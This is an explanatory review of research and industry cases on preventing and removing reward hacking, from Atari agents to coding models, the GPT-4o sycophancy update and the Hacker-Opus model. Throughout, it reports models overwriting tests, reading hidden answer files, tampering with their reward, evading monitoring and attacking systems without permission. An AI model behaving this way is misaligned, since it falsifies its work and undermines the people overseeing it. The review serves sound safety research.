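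In Pong, even the blocked agent still attempted about one catastrophe per hundred episodes, and Saunders and colleagues investigated why. Making the agent always choose its most likely action did not help. Freezing its weights cut the attempts to about 0.3 per hundred episodes, and doing both eliminated them. The researchers conclude that the agent kept forgetting what it had learned about catastrophic actions. After it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing one still varied between one in a billion and three in ten. An agent that has stopped trying an action gets no new evidence against it, while training on the rest of the game keeps changing the same network.

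One of their tests started with an agent that had learned to enter Pong's forbidden zone because earlier training had rewarded it for doing so. The blocker stopped every attempt, and the agent still mastered the game. The blocker therefore prevented harm, but this result does not establish whether the agent stopped trying to enter the zone.

The failure in Road Runner involved a real reward hack. Agents learn to die at a precise moment so that they repeat the first level, where they earn more points than on the second. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, which the classifier did not recognise as dangerous. Deaths rose almost to the level seen without oversight. Blocking had not removed the agent's tendency to exploit the score, or at least had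 not stopped it from finding the exploit again. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data, and the retrained classifier cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

The amount of human labour depends on how often the agent misbehaves. In Pong, each observation took 0.8 seconds to judge, one in 166 was catastrophic, and the classifier needed about 120 catastrophic examples, which comes to 4.4 hours of labelling. If only one observation in 100,000 had been catastrophic, finding the same number of examples would have taken about 110 days. Examples of an established hack take less labour to collect, because the model produces them often.

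Interruptions can also reduce the number of those examples. After the person blocked the Space Invaders agent from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and rarely went near the other barriers. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting enough examples would have taken 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in other positions.

### Ending the rollouts of language-model agents

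No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to isolate the effect of ending a language model's rollout when a monitor detects a hack. Wong and colleagues compared penalties with dropping rollouts. Teams that train coding agents mostly report closing the loophole. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that agents read the solution in a project's version history or edited the test files, and describes hiding the history and reverting the edits. *Maco-RL* also describes removing history that contained the solutions. Liu and colleagues had no such defence in one run, and the share of rollouts that looked ahead in the history rose from about 5 percent at step 10 to 99 percent by step 200.

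Trainers do end rollouts early for faults other than reward hacking. In a test on 160 programming tasks, Liu and colleagues first let rollouts continue after malformed commands, as is standard, and training collapsed by the eleventh pass through the tasks. When they instead ended such rollouts immediately with zero reward, the success rate plateaued at 74.5 percent, then collapsed from the 42nd pass. Other software had repaired some of the malformed commands before the check ran, so those commands could still earn reward. When the researchers also checked the model's raw output, training no longer collapsed. The fault persisted where it could still earn reward, as reward hacks do when a monitor misses them. But the researchers introduced early ending and zero reward together, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

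Cutting off a response can be simply a way of withholding reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes ThinkPrune, a method that gives zero reward to any response longer than a set limit and tightens the limit in stages. The model learns to reason more briefly. However, length, like padding, is easier to train away than a hack that a model commits every time.

A trainer can also score an incomplete rollout by predicting its final reward. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) trained a coding model this way. The model solved 51.6 percent of test problems, against 49.7 percent with complete rollouts, and training used about half as many tokens. This would work poorly for interrupted hacks if the predictor had learned from rollouts in which the hack was rewarded, because it would credit the hack with the reward it was about to earn, as truncation does.

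Another option is to block only the offending command and let the rollout continue. If the model then solves the task, GRPO reinforces the blocked attempt along with the solution. Liu and colleagues make this argument about malformed commands that the software helps the model correct. Ending the rollout avoids the problem but loses any honest solution that might have followed, which matters most for a model that rarely produces one.

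A researcher could isolate the effect of interruption by starting two runs from the same hacking checkpoint with the same monitor. Both runs would give each detected hack zero reward, but one would stop it immediately and the other would let it finish. Under GRPO, the hack would get the same advantage in both runs, so the updates would differ mainly in the tokens after the stop. The researcher could then switch off the monitor, leave the loophole open, and see whether either run had removed the hack or only kept it from finishing.

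## Changing the reward, the update or the instructions

A trainer can also change the reward function, which parts of the network learn from a suspect rollout, or what the prompt permits. Most experiments on these methods tested whether they prevent hacking in models that rarely hacked at the start. At least one of the methods would probably preserve a hack that the model had already learned.

### Repairing the reward with comparisons

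Designers usually fix a faulty reward by hand: they train an agent, watch what it does, edit the reward and train again. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* automates this. The method keeps the designers' own reward and learns a correction g, a neural network that adjusts the reward for each step:

r_repaired = r_proxy + g

Each round starts by training a policy on the current reward. A person then compares pairs of attempts drawn from this policy and a reference policy, such as a rough imitation of human practice, and picks the better attempt in each pair. Finally, the method fits g to all the comparisons so far, assuming that a person prefers attempt 1 to attempt 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂))), where R₁ and R₂ are the total repaired rewards of the two attempts.

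Many corrections can explain the same comparison. If a person prefers a clumsy attempt to a hack, g could raise the reward for the clumsy attempt or lower it for the hack. The method therefore minimises

L = L_pref + λ₁ · mean[g(1)² + g(2)²] + λ₂ · mean[g(preferred)²]

where L_pref measures disagreement with the comparisons. The λ₁ term covers pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly, and discourages any change to them. The λ₂ term covers pairs that it ranked wrongly, and discourages changes to the preferred attempt, so most of the correction falls on the other one.

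Suppose the original reward gives 5 to a hack, 4 to the intended solution and 1 to the reference policy's clumsy attempt, while their true values are 0, 4 and 1. The first policy hacks, and the person prefers the clumsy attempt to the hack. If g lowers the hack's reward below 1, the reward matches this preference and the next policy learns the intended solution. Raising the clumsy attempt's reward to 6 would also match the preference, but the next policy would learn to be clumsy.

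The same caution can end the repair too early. If the next policy is only slightly better than the reference, the person prefers it, and the original reward already ranks that pair correctly, so the method leaves g unchanged. The researchers construct a case in which the method stops at such a policy before finding the best one.

They prove that if the policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy by the true reward. The proof assumes error-free comparisons of every pair of attempts the two policies can produce, and a repaired reward that agrees with all of them. It also assumes that people compare attempts by regret, which is the reward each attempt gave up relative to the best available actions. The experiments instead used noisy comparisons of total reward. A second theorem limits the total shortfall during learning, but it covers a version with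 extra exploration that they did not use in the main experiments. Even when the first guarantee holds, a policy could still hack the reward as long as it beat a poor reference policy.

The experiments covered four simulated tasks: setting lockdown rules, giving insulin, merging traffic and watering tomatoes. In the traffic task, the original reward is based on average speed, and the trained vehicles learn to block the on-ramp so that cars already on the motorway can drive fast. For the numbers of comparisons tested, repairing the reward matched or beat every alternative, including learning a whole reward from comparisons. In every task except traffic, it was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round.

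A simulated person with access to the true reward made between 361 and 6,241 comparisons per round. At a minute each, the largest batch would take a real person 104 hours. Doubling the noise in the comparisons made the results worse in the tomato task. In the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward made the policy worse, so the repaired reward probably still had exploitable flaws.

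These experiments tested whether repair prevents hacking, because each round restarted the policy from the reference policy's weights, or from random weights in the tomato task. Repair could also help remove existing hacking, but only if the hacking policy sometimes tries an alternative.

### Paying for good conduct only when the answer is right

When a reward has several parts, a model can hack whichever part is easiest to earn. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes this in a language model that answers questions by searching for information. The main part of the reward was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how much the words of the answer overlap with those of the correct answer. Verma added a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved passages, and deductions for frequent searches, repeated searches and malformed commands.

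At step 500, about 26.8 percent of the model's answers to held-out questions exactly matched the correct ones. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9 percent. Training collapsed around step 1,302. Verma suspected that the limit on response length had caused this and doubled it, but training collapsed again.

The remedy was to multiply the extras by a gate that stays closed when the answer is wrong:

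reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · extras

σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so the gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. In the invented example below, one strategy produces well-supported, economical answers that are always wrong. The other produces less tidy answers, of which 40 percent are exactly right and the rest are completely wrong.

| Strategy | Average F1 | Extras | Average additive reward | Average gated reward |
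|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy and always wrong | 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Untidy and right 40% of the time | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The additive reward favours the strategy that never answers correctly, while the gated reward favours the other. Among correct answers, the gated reward still gives tidier ones more. An answer with extras of 0.6 receives 1.44, compared with 1.07 for one with extras of 0.1.

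The gate also cancels the deductions when an answer is wrong, so a wrong answer after twenty repeated searches scores the same as a wrong answer after one. This could encourage wasteful searching on difficult questions. Verma warns that if nearly every answer is wrong, the gate stays closed and the model gets almost no signal. The gate protects only the secondary parts of the reward. A model that overwrites its tests falsifies the correctness score and opens the gate.

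Verma gives two reasons for using a smooth gate instead of a switch between 0 and 1. A smooth gate awards partial credit to partly correct answers, which is useful. It also keeps the reward differentiable, but this does not matter for policy-gradient methods, which never differentiate the reward.

Verma reports that the hacking stopped once the gate was in place, but this is one practitioner's account and the follow-up runs only partly support it. A run without the gate did worse but did not collapse, and Verma concludes that gating does more to improve the quality of training than to prevent collapse. When introducing the gate, Verma does not say whether the gated run started afresh or from the collapsed model, so the result cannot count as evidence that the gate removed hacking the model had already learned.

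### Rejecting experience before learning from it

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* leaves the reward alone and controls which experiences the agent learns from. The agent keeps a model R of the reward for each action and an estimate Q of the longer-term value. When a step brings a reward that differs from R's prediction, the software makes two copies of the agent. It trains one on the existing data and the other on the same data plus the new step, then scores the behaviour of both by

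G = R₀ + γR₁ + … + γ^(n−1)R_(n−1) + γ^n Q

This is the predicted reward over the next n steps, discounted by γ, plus the estimated value of what follows. The software computes it with the R and Q that the agent had before the new step. It accepts the step only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other copy. Otherwise, it discards the step and resets the environment.

In one of the test environments, each diamond adds 1 to the reward per step and each rock subtracts 1, but a switch makes each rock appear to add 10. An agent trained only without the switch predicts −1 for a rock. When a rock first brings 10, a copy of the agent that is updated on this reward starts collecting rocks. That copy scores lower under the old estimates, in which rocks are still worth −1, so the software rejects the update.

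The researchers prove that if the score is within ε of the true return for both copies, the method rejects every step that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. The margin is 2ε because the two scores can err in opposite directions. The proof assumes an accurate score, and getting one in practice requires earlier data without any hacks. For the gridworlds, the researchers collected these data from versions without the loophole. For the simulated robot tasks, they used random movements, which rarely trigger the hack.

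The method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward across four gridworlds and three robot tasks, with ten runs of each, while ordinary agents hacked the reward. In the tomato-watering task, this required a forecast based on the true state of the world, because a bucket makes every tomato look watered to the agent. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long in the robot tasks.

Much of the benefit seems to come from the clean data. Without pretraining, the method did no better than its ordinary counterpart in a gridworld where the agent moves a box, but 300 pretraining steps were enough for every run to avoid the hack. The researchers also dropped the accept-or-reject test and trained an agent on the predictions of a frozen reward model fitted to the clean data. This agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, but it failed badly where the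 frozen model contained errors.

Punishing the rejected steps worked less well than discarding them. Punished steps stay in the agent's data, so both copies learn to avoid the hack during the forecast. The copies then behave alike, and the test can no longer detect that the new step would lead to hacking.

All these experiments tested whether the rule prevents hacking. In an agent that already hacks, the same rule could preserve the hack. Suppose the agent values the hack at 1 and the intended solution at 0.5, and the trainer stops rewarding the hack. The first unrewarded hack is surprising, so the software makes its two copies. The copy that learns from the step hacks less, so it scores lower under the old estimates, and the software discards the step. The software would then keep discarding the evidence that the hack no longer earns reward.

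The researchers did not test this case, but they acknowledge a related limit. If the reward model has learned to assign high reward to the boosts in CoastRunners, the method will not reject policies that collect them. To remove a hack with this method, a trainer would first have to fit new estimates to data without the hack.

### Storing the hack in parameters that can be deleted

GRAFT, short for gradient routing adapter fine-tuning, lets the hack keep its reward and controls where the network stores what it learns. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* adds two small groups of neurons, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter, to each layer of a frozen model. For a model with eight billion parameters, each adapter has about 28 million. The updates are

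retain adapter: unflagged rollouts + 0 × flagged rollouts + anchor rollouts

forget adapter: unflagged rollouts + 2 × flagged rollouts

After training, the researchers delete the forget adapter. The anchor rollouts come from a different task that lacks the loophole and run with only the retain adapter switched on, so the model gets practice in the form people will use.

A flagged rollout updates only one of the two adapters, so the factor of 2 keeps the total reinforcement about as strong as usual. Without it, flagged hacks would increase more slowly than unflagged ones, so flagging would in effect penalise them.

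The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on the arithmetic task from *Countdown-Code*, where the model can edit both the problem and its test. After imitating solutions that included a few hacks, the model hacked in 4.7 percent of its answers. It solved 60.2 percent of problems in a version of the task without the loophole. The monitor detected every answer that replaced the test with one that always passes, but it missed all other hacks, such as deleting the check that each number appears exactly once or substituting an easier problem.

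With no intervention, the model learned to replace the test in most rollouts, and two of three runs collapsed. When the researchers penalised flagged rollouts, the model stopped replacing the test but learned to delete the check on the numbers in about 26 percent of rollouts, up from 1.6 percent at the start. The size of the penalty made little difference.

The penalised model hacked in 28 percent of rollouts, counting all types of hack. A developer who saw only the training reward and the monitor's flags would have chosen it over every other method in the comparison except GRAFT, and might have thought it did not hack.

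With both adapters on, the GRAFT model replaced the test in up to 38 percent of rollouts. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, the model's total hack rate was 1.6 percent, averaged over eight runs, and it solved 79.2 percent of the problems without the loophole. The paper's text gives the gain as roughly 16 points, but its table implies 19. In a control version, both adapters learned from every rollout before the researchers deleted one. That model solved about as many problems but still hacked in roughly 22 percent of rollouts, so the lower hack rate comes from the routing and not from deleting an adapter.

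Surprisingly, the undetected hacks did not spread, even though they also updated the retain adapter. The researchers think the reward for the detected hack left the undetected ones little to gain. Suppose the model replaces the test in 80 percent of its attempts at a problem it cannot solve, and earns 1 each time. The average reward is then 0.8, so an undetected hack that also earns 1 is only 0.2 above average. If the trainer withholds the reward for replacing the test, the average falls to nearly zero and the undetected hack is almost 1 above it, so each instance is reinforced about five times as strongly.

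This explanation does not account for all the results. The researchers also trained a much smaller model on six toy tasks, and in some of them it produced undetectable hacks throughout training. In one task, the words "actually", "exactly", "quite" and "indeed" each earned a bonus, and the monitor missed only "indeed". Penalties taught the model to use "indeed" consistently, while GRAFT largely avoided this. The researchers suggest that the forget adapter may learn features that detected and undetected hacks share, but say their evidence for this is limited.

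GRAFT failed in some variations. When the researchers swapped the detectable and undetectable words in an addition task, the final model hacked about 60 percent of the time. Without anchor rollouts, performance on the intended task fell nearly to zero in two of the six toy tasks, though omitting them made no significant difference for Qwen3-8B. In a sorting task, the model with both adapters hacked on every problem, so the retain adapter had no honest solutions to learn from, and penalties did slightly better than GRAFT. The researchers chose tasks and monitors for which penalties lead to undetected hacks, so the comparison does not show how often penalties fail elsewhere.

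They also tested a supervised version by training Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained hacks. Only a fifth of the hacking sessions were labelled. When a prompt told the trained model to subvert the task, it hacked in none of 99 new tasks, compared with about 30 percent for both the model before this training and one trained on perfectly filtered data. The researchers trained each model only once. They note that refusing to hack when instructed to may be undesirable, because the model is disobeying its user.

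Deleting the forget adapter removes a hack that the full network has learned, but only because the trainer began separating the hack before it became common. If the original model already hacks, the behaviour is in its frozen weights, and deleting the adapter doesn't change them. Flagged rollouts don't update the retain adapter, so it can't learn from them to counteract the hack. A trainer who discovers a hack late would probably have to return to an earlier checkpoint and retrain with GRAFT.

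### Permitting the hack during training

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that permits or requests the hack, then removes the instruction before people use the model. The hack still earns full reward. Researchers hope the model learns to hack when the instruction is present without becoming more inclined to hack when it is absent.

An instruction that permits hacking can help by leaving the model less to learn and by tying what it does learn to a particular prompt. Suppose a model hacks 5 percent of the time without permission and 90 percent with it, and that training raises the rate to 99.9 percent under whichever prompt the trainer uses. Training would then raise the log-odds of hacking by 9.9 without permission, but only by 4.7 with it.

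If half of that smaller rise carries over when the trainer removes the permission, the model ends up hacking 36 percent of the time. A stronger instruction, under which the model already hacks 99 percent of the time, reduces the rise to 2.3 and the final rate to 14 percent. These invented figures show why a prompt that elicits the hack more reliably should protect the model better, and why some hacking may remain.

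In the Qwen3-8B experiment, the researchers tried several inoculation instructions and reported the most effective. Some told the model to rewrite the test, while others were permissive, such as "It's fine to make the test pass without genuinely solving the problem." The researchers used the monitor only to choose candidate prompts before training. Inoculation reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and the inoculated model solved fewer problems than the GRAFT model. The comparison may understate inoculation's effectiveness, because the researchers tuned the learning rate only for GRAFT.

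In a second version, half of the problems had no loophole, and the model was told so on each of them. Inoculation then matched GRAFT on both hacking and problem-solving, probably because the model could keep learning arithmetic from the problems without a loophole even if it hacked all the others.

The researchers also measured how often the models from the first version hacked on two sets of programming problems. The table shows the rates for all types of hack added together.

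| Training on the arithmetic task | Hack rate on HumanEval | Hack rate on LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the initial imitation | 1% | 12% |
| No intervention | 29% | 63% |
| Penalty for detected hacks | 7% | 39% |
| Inoculation prompting | 6% | 25% |
| GRAFT | 1% | 10% |

With penalties, the model still hacked over three times as often on LeetCode as it had before training. *Countdown-Code* found that larger penalties in the arithmetic task reduced hacking elsewhere, but every hack in the arithmetic task was detectable. GRAFT had an advantage on LeetCode because its anchor rollouts came from an honest version of those problems. A model trained only on the anchor task hacked about 9 percent of the time on LeetCode, slightly less often than the GRAFT model.

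Inoculation needs no monitor during training, but a model that hacks when permitted produces fewer honest solutions to learn from. It may also hack again if a user's prompt resembles the permission. Inoculation is designed as a preventive method. If a model already hacks nearly every time without permission, adding permission changes little, and the hack still earns full reward, so training does not discourage it.

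### Discouraging the hack, then training as if it were permitted

Recontextualization, which Azarbal and others introduced in 2025, uses one prompt to generate rollouts and another to train on them. The model attempts the task under a prompt that discourages hacking. The trainer then swaps in a prompt that permits hacking and updates the model as if it had written its answers under that prompt. From the honest answers, the model learns to work honestly even when hacking is allowed, and it learns to associate any remaining hacks with permission. Swapping prompts in the other direction made GPT-4o-mini hack more in the experiment described earlier.

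The effect depends on the kind of training. Let q be the hack rate under the discouraging prompt and p the rate under the permissive one. If the model simply imitates the answers, the average push on its log-odds of hacking under the permissive prompt is

q − p

This is negative whenever the discouraging prompt works, so imitation lowers the hack rate towards q. Reinforcement learning that subtracts the average reward gives a different result. If a hack earns E more than the alternative, the average push is

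q(1 − q) · E

As long as hacking earns more reward than not hacking, the update still reinforces it, only more slowly. If the discouraging prompt lowers the hack rate from 10 percent to 1 percent, the push toward hacking falls to about a ninth of its size. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so with large groups the push falls only to about a third. On this simple model, recontextualization alone would delay a hack in reinforcement learning but would not stop it.

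The method depends on the model hacking less often when the prompt discourages it. Otherwise, the rollouts contain no more honest work than before. Training a model to disregard a permission in its prompt might also make it worse at following other instructions. The GRAFT experiments did not include recontextualization, so they do not show how it compares with inoculation on the same task.

The discouraging prompt could be more useful for removing hacking when combined with withholding reward. Suppose a model hacks 99 percent of the time under its ordinary prompt but 60 percent of the time when told not to, and a fifth of its honest attempts succeed. If hacks earn nothing, the discouraging prompt raises the share of groups of sixteen with a rewarded answer from the 3 percent calculated earlier to 74 percent. A trainer could generate rollouts with the discouraging prompt and apply the updates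 under the ordinary one, which would give a model that almost always hacks many more honest solutions to learn from.

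## Evidence from production training and released models

A few companies have described how they dealt with behaviour that training had mistakenly rewarded in commercial models used by millions of people. Their aim was to repair a product rather than run an experiment, and the quickest repair is often to replace the model or change its instructions. Neither repair shows whether the behaviour would have faded once it stopped earning reward.

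### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the way the company had combined its rewards probably caused this.

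The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial separately, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, so the ratings are the main suspected cause but not a proven one.

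An invented example shows how changing only the weights on two rewards could make training favour flattery. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than a frank one, and user ratings score it 0.5 higher. If the primary reward has 90 percent of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the flattering answer scores 0.22 lower overall. If the primary reward has 60 percent, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher.

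OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The previous version was more balanced, but it had never gone through the faulty training, so the rollback provides no evidence about extinction. It was the production equivalent of returning to a checkpoint from before a hack appeared. The new system prompt was applied to the sycophantic model itself, but only for about a day, and it did not change the weights. OpenAI gave no figures for its effect.

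OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also announced changes to training techniques, system prompts and guardrails. If later versions were less sycophantic, any of these changes could be the reason. Even retraining the faulty model without the user ratings would not have tested withholding reward alone, because the primary reward apparently penalised sycophancy. In the example above, deleting the ratings leaves flattery scoring 0.3 lower than the alternative, so training would discourage it.

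OpenAI missed the problem in its checks before release. None of them tracked sycophancy, and the trial with a small group of users relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A behaviour that had spread because it earned good ratings was unlikely to score badly in such a trial. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the numbers were favourable.

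### The goblins

OpenAI's other case is closer to a test, because the company identified a particular reward and withdrew it. Its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after GPT-5.1 launched.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit of using creature words to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. During training, a reward encouraged this personality's playful style. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems and found that this reward tended to score those with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked. The designers had wanted playfulness in general, but creature words were an easy way to earn the reward.

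The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Although the reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, mentions without that prompt rose during training by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The drop could have happened without any change in the model. Removing the Nerdy prompt alone would cut total mentions by about two thirds if the conversations that had used it became like all the others.

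OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data containing creature words, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the habit. It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creature references, which implies that the model itself still had the habit.

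It is unclear how much of GPT-5.5's training took place without the reward, so this may not be a case of a behaviour outliving its reward. GPT-5.5 could also have learned the habit by imitation. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data that GPT-5.5 was trained to imitate, and it describes a loop in which a model's own outputs become supervised training data. Imitation makes a word more probable whether or not any reward favours it. In *Countdown-Code*, a small share of hacked solutions in such data was enough to start most of the models hacking later.

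Withdrawing a reward may not remove a habit from a series of models if each one learns from its predecessor's writing. Filtering the training data addresses this, but OpenAI changed the reward and the data together, so if the habit declined in later models, it would be unclear which change was responsible. OpenAI reported no results from a model trained entirely after both changes.

### Closing loopholes during a training run

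Teams that train coding agents can often withhold reward more cleanly by removing the flaw that a hack depends on. *Maco-RL* describes this in CodeWorld, an environment where the agent must add a missing feature to an existing program. Finished copies of the code remained in build folders, package archives and caches. In one early run, agents recovered the answer from such places in 12.33 percent of all rollouts and 42.84 percent of those that earned any reward.

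The researchers deleted the leaked copies and protected the test files. Copying then earned nothing, even without a monitor, so this was extinction in the strict sense. But with no copies left to find, a trainer would have to test whether the tendency to copy had gone by counting the agent's searches for leaked code, or by planting a copy in a test environment and seeing whether the agent used it.

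Such searching could persist. An agent that looks for leaked code, finds none and then writes the feature itself still earns full reward, so training reinforces the search along with the solution. On harder tasks, training may not update the agent at all. In an initial screening, a faster model failed all eight attempts on 83 percent of the eligible CodeWorld tasks.

The same project had more trouble with a set of simulated office tasks, in which a language model did part of the grading. The grader was too lenient towards malformed commands. At step 93, one rollout earned the full reward although the software had rejected its commands 90 times in 144 turns. Two steps later, all 256 rollouts used for training contained rejected commands, which affected 94.3 percent of turns, and the reward collapsed. Three times, the researchers had to go back to an earlier checkpoint and change the rules.

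| Trouble at step | Restarted from step | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 70 | Deduct 0.1 for each malformed command, with a minimum reward of zero |
| 146 | 130 | Halve the response budget and cut the limit from 150 turns to 50 |
| 187 | 170 | End the rollout with zero reward at the first malformed command |

The later repairs kept the earlier rules. After the third repair, training was stable to step 270. The first two repairs had lasted 76 and 57 steps, so the third's 100 steps without a collapse are encouraging but not conclusive.

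Under the first repair, ten malformed commands cancel a full reward, and because the reward can't go below zero, ninety are penalised no more than ten. A model that makes at least ten such errors in every rollout therefore gains nothing by making a few fewer. Ending the rollout at the first error removes this problem, as long as the model still produces some rollouts with no errors. The model from step 95 produced none in its last batch, so under the final rule nearly all its rollouts would have scored zero, leaving almost no differences in reward to learn from. Going back to an earlier checkpoint avoided this difficulty but left untested whether withholding reward could have repaired the collapsed model.

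### A model that behaved well without a grader

In 2026, Anthropic researchers deliberately let a large model learn to hack by training it on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. The model, which they called Hacker-Opus, was the size of the company's Opus models. They considered it a plausible stand-in for the result of a real training run in which the company had made no serious effort to prevent or detect reward hacking.

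The model learned to hack these environments, and it misbehaved more seriously in simulated tests. To score well, it attacked computer systems it had no permission to touch, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around monitoring. The checkpoint from which this training started never made an unauthorised attack in the same tests, so the training is a likely cause. The researchers call the link to real security incidents tentative.

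Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or where misbehaving could not earn a high reward, even though nobody had tried to remove its hacking. A model that had lost the habit would have looked the same, so a low hack rate in a test without a grader does not help show whether hacking has been removed.

The mix of tests matters for the same reason. Suppose a model hacks in 80 percent of tasks where it can see a grader and in 1 percent of other tasks. Tests with no visible grader would give a hack rate of 1 percent. If one test in twenty had a visible grader, the overall rate would still be only about 5 percent, which a developer could mistake for a small remaining problem spread across all kinds of task. Developers should look for the behaviour in the setting where it used to earn reward, as researchers do when they test for renewal in animals.

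The researchers concluded that Hacker-Opus seeks reward within the task at hand. They found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current episode. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI defines reward-seeking more generally as forming beliefs about what the grader rewards and acting on them. It reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward.

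This kind of model is a difficult case for extinction. If a monitor cancels the reward for hacks, the model may learn only which graders catch them, and hack again when a grader seems easier to fool. Tests with the training monitor on would not reveal this.

Anthropic has had a related problem with its released models. In an assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, the company wrote that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that target such behaviour, including a security exercise with no permitted solution. This is a sensible design because the incentive to hack is greatest when honest work can't succeed.

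Anthropic also renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that give models an incentive to misbehave. A model that already hacks has a chance to unlearn the hack only in the fixed environments. Neither measure is likely to catch every hack, and one of the Hacker-Opus researchers recommends adding inoculation prompting to limit the effects of those that are missed.

### Hacking that repeats within a session

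A hack can also become more frequent without any training, because a model's earlier actions remain in its context. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) studied this by planting loopholes in text games. They gave the model a simulated file system with the answer in a hidden file. The software recorded a hack whenever the model read that file, so counting hacks required no judgement.

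In one experiment, models played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, in a single session with memory of the earlier games. GPT-5-codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 sessions. They often took several games to find and use the hidden file. Once a model had hacked, it was almost certain to hack again. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi-K2.5 never hacked in this test.

Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", which suggests more than the experiment can establish. Once a model knows where the answer is, reading it takes far less work than solving the puzzle. A model that finds the answer file in the sixth game and uses it from then on hacks in half of its games overall but in every game after the first hack. Knowing about the file is enough to produce that pattern. To test whether the act of hacking adds anything, an experimenter could compare a new session that starts with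 a note giving the file's location with a session in which the model has already used the file.

The hidden file held the correct answer, so the experiment did not withhold the benefit of the hack. An easy extension would put wrong answers in the file halfway through a session. If the model stopped reading the file after a few failures, its repeated use of the hack would have depended on success. If it kept reading, something else would be sustaining the behaviour, at least for the rest of that session. Either result would concern how the model uses information in its context, since its weights would not change between sessions.

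Repetition affects how a trainer should measure removal. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of starting to hack in any game and then hacks in every later game. A test of single games gives a hack rate of 2 percent. Over ten-game sessions, 18 percent of sessions contain a hack, and the model hacks in about 10 percent of all games. Short tests can therefore make a hack look much rarer than it will be in long agent sessions.

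In single games, Roth and colleagues also varied the difficulty and the instructions. Most models hacked more as the games became harder, which agrees with the training experiments on difficult problems. Telling the models not to hack reduced hacking in all five models tested, but did not eliminate it. Instructions like those OpenAI used against sycophancy and goblins can therefore reduce a behaviour, but the lower rate is not evidence that the model has lost the behaviour.

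### Hack rates in released models

The AI security company Gray Swan launched a public comparison of models, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the tracker's reward-hacking test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. A model fails if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

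GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were at 4.1 percent, Grok 4.7 at 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 percent. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, and that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

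The difference between the top and bottom of the ranking is too large to be sampling error. Small differences near the top mean less, because there are only 25 scenarios. If all scenarios counted equally, a model that hacked every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent, so a low average can hide consistent hacking in a particular scenario.

Tests by Roth and colleagues on an earlier set of models show how much the hacking rate can depend on the loophole. The table gives the share of three-game sessions with at least one hack.

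| Model | Reads a hidden solution | Exploits a bug in the game | Reads the opponent's instructions | Edits the opponent's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
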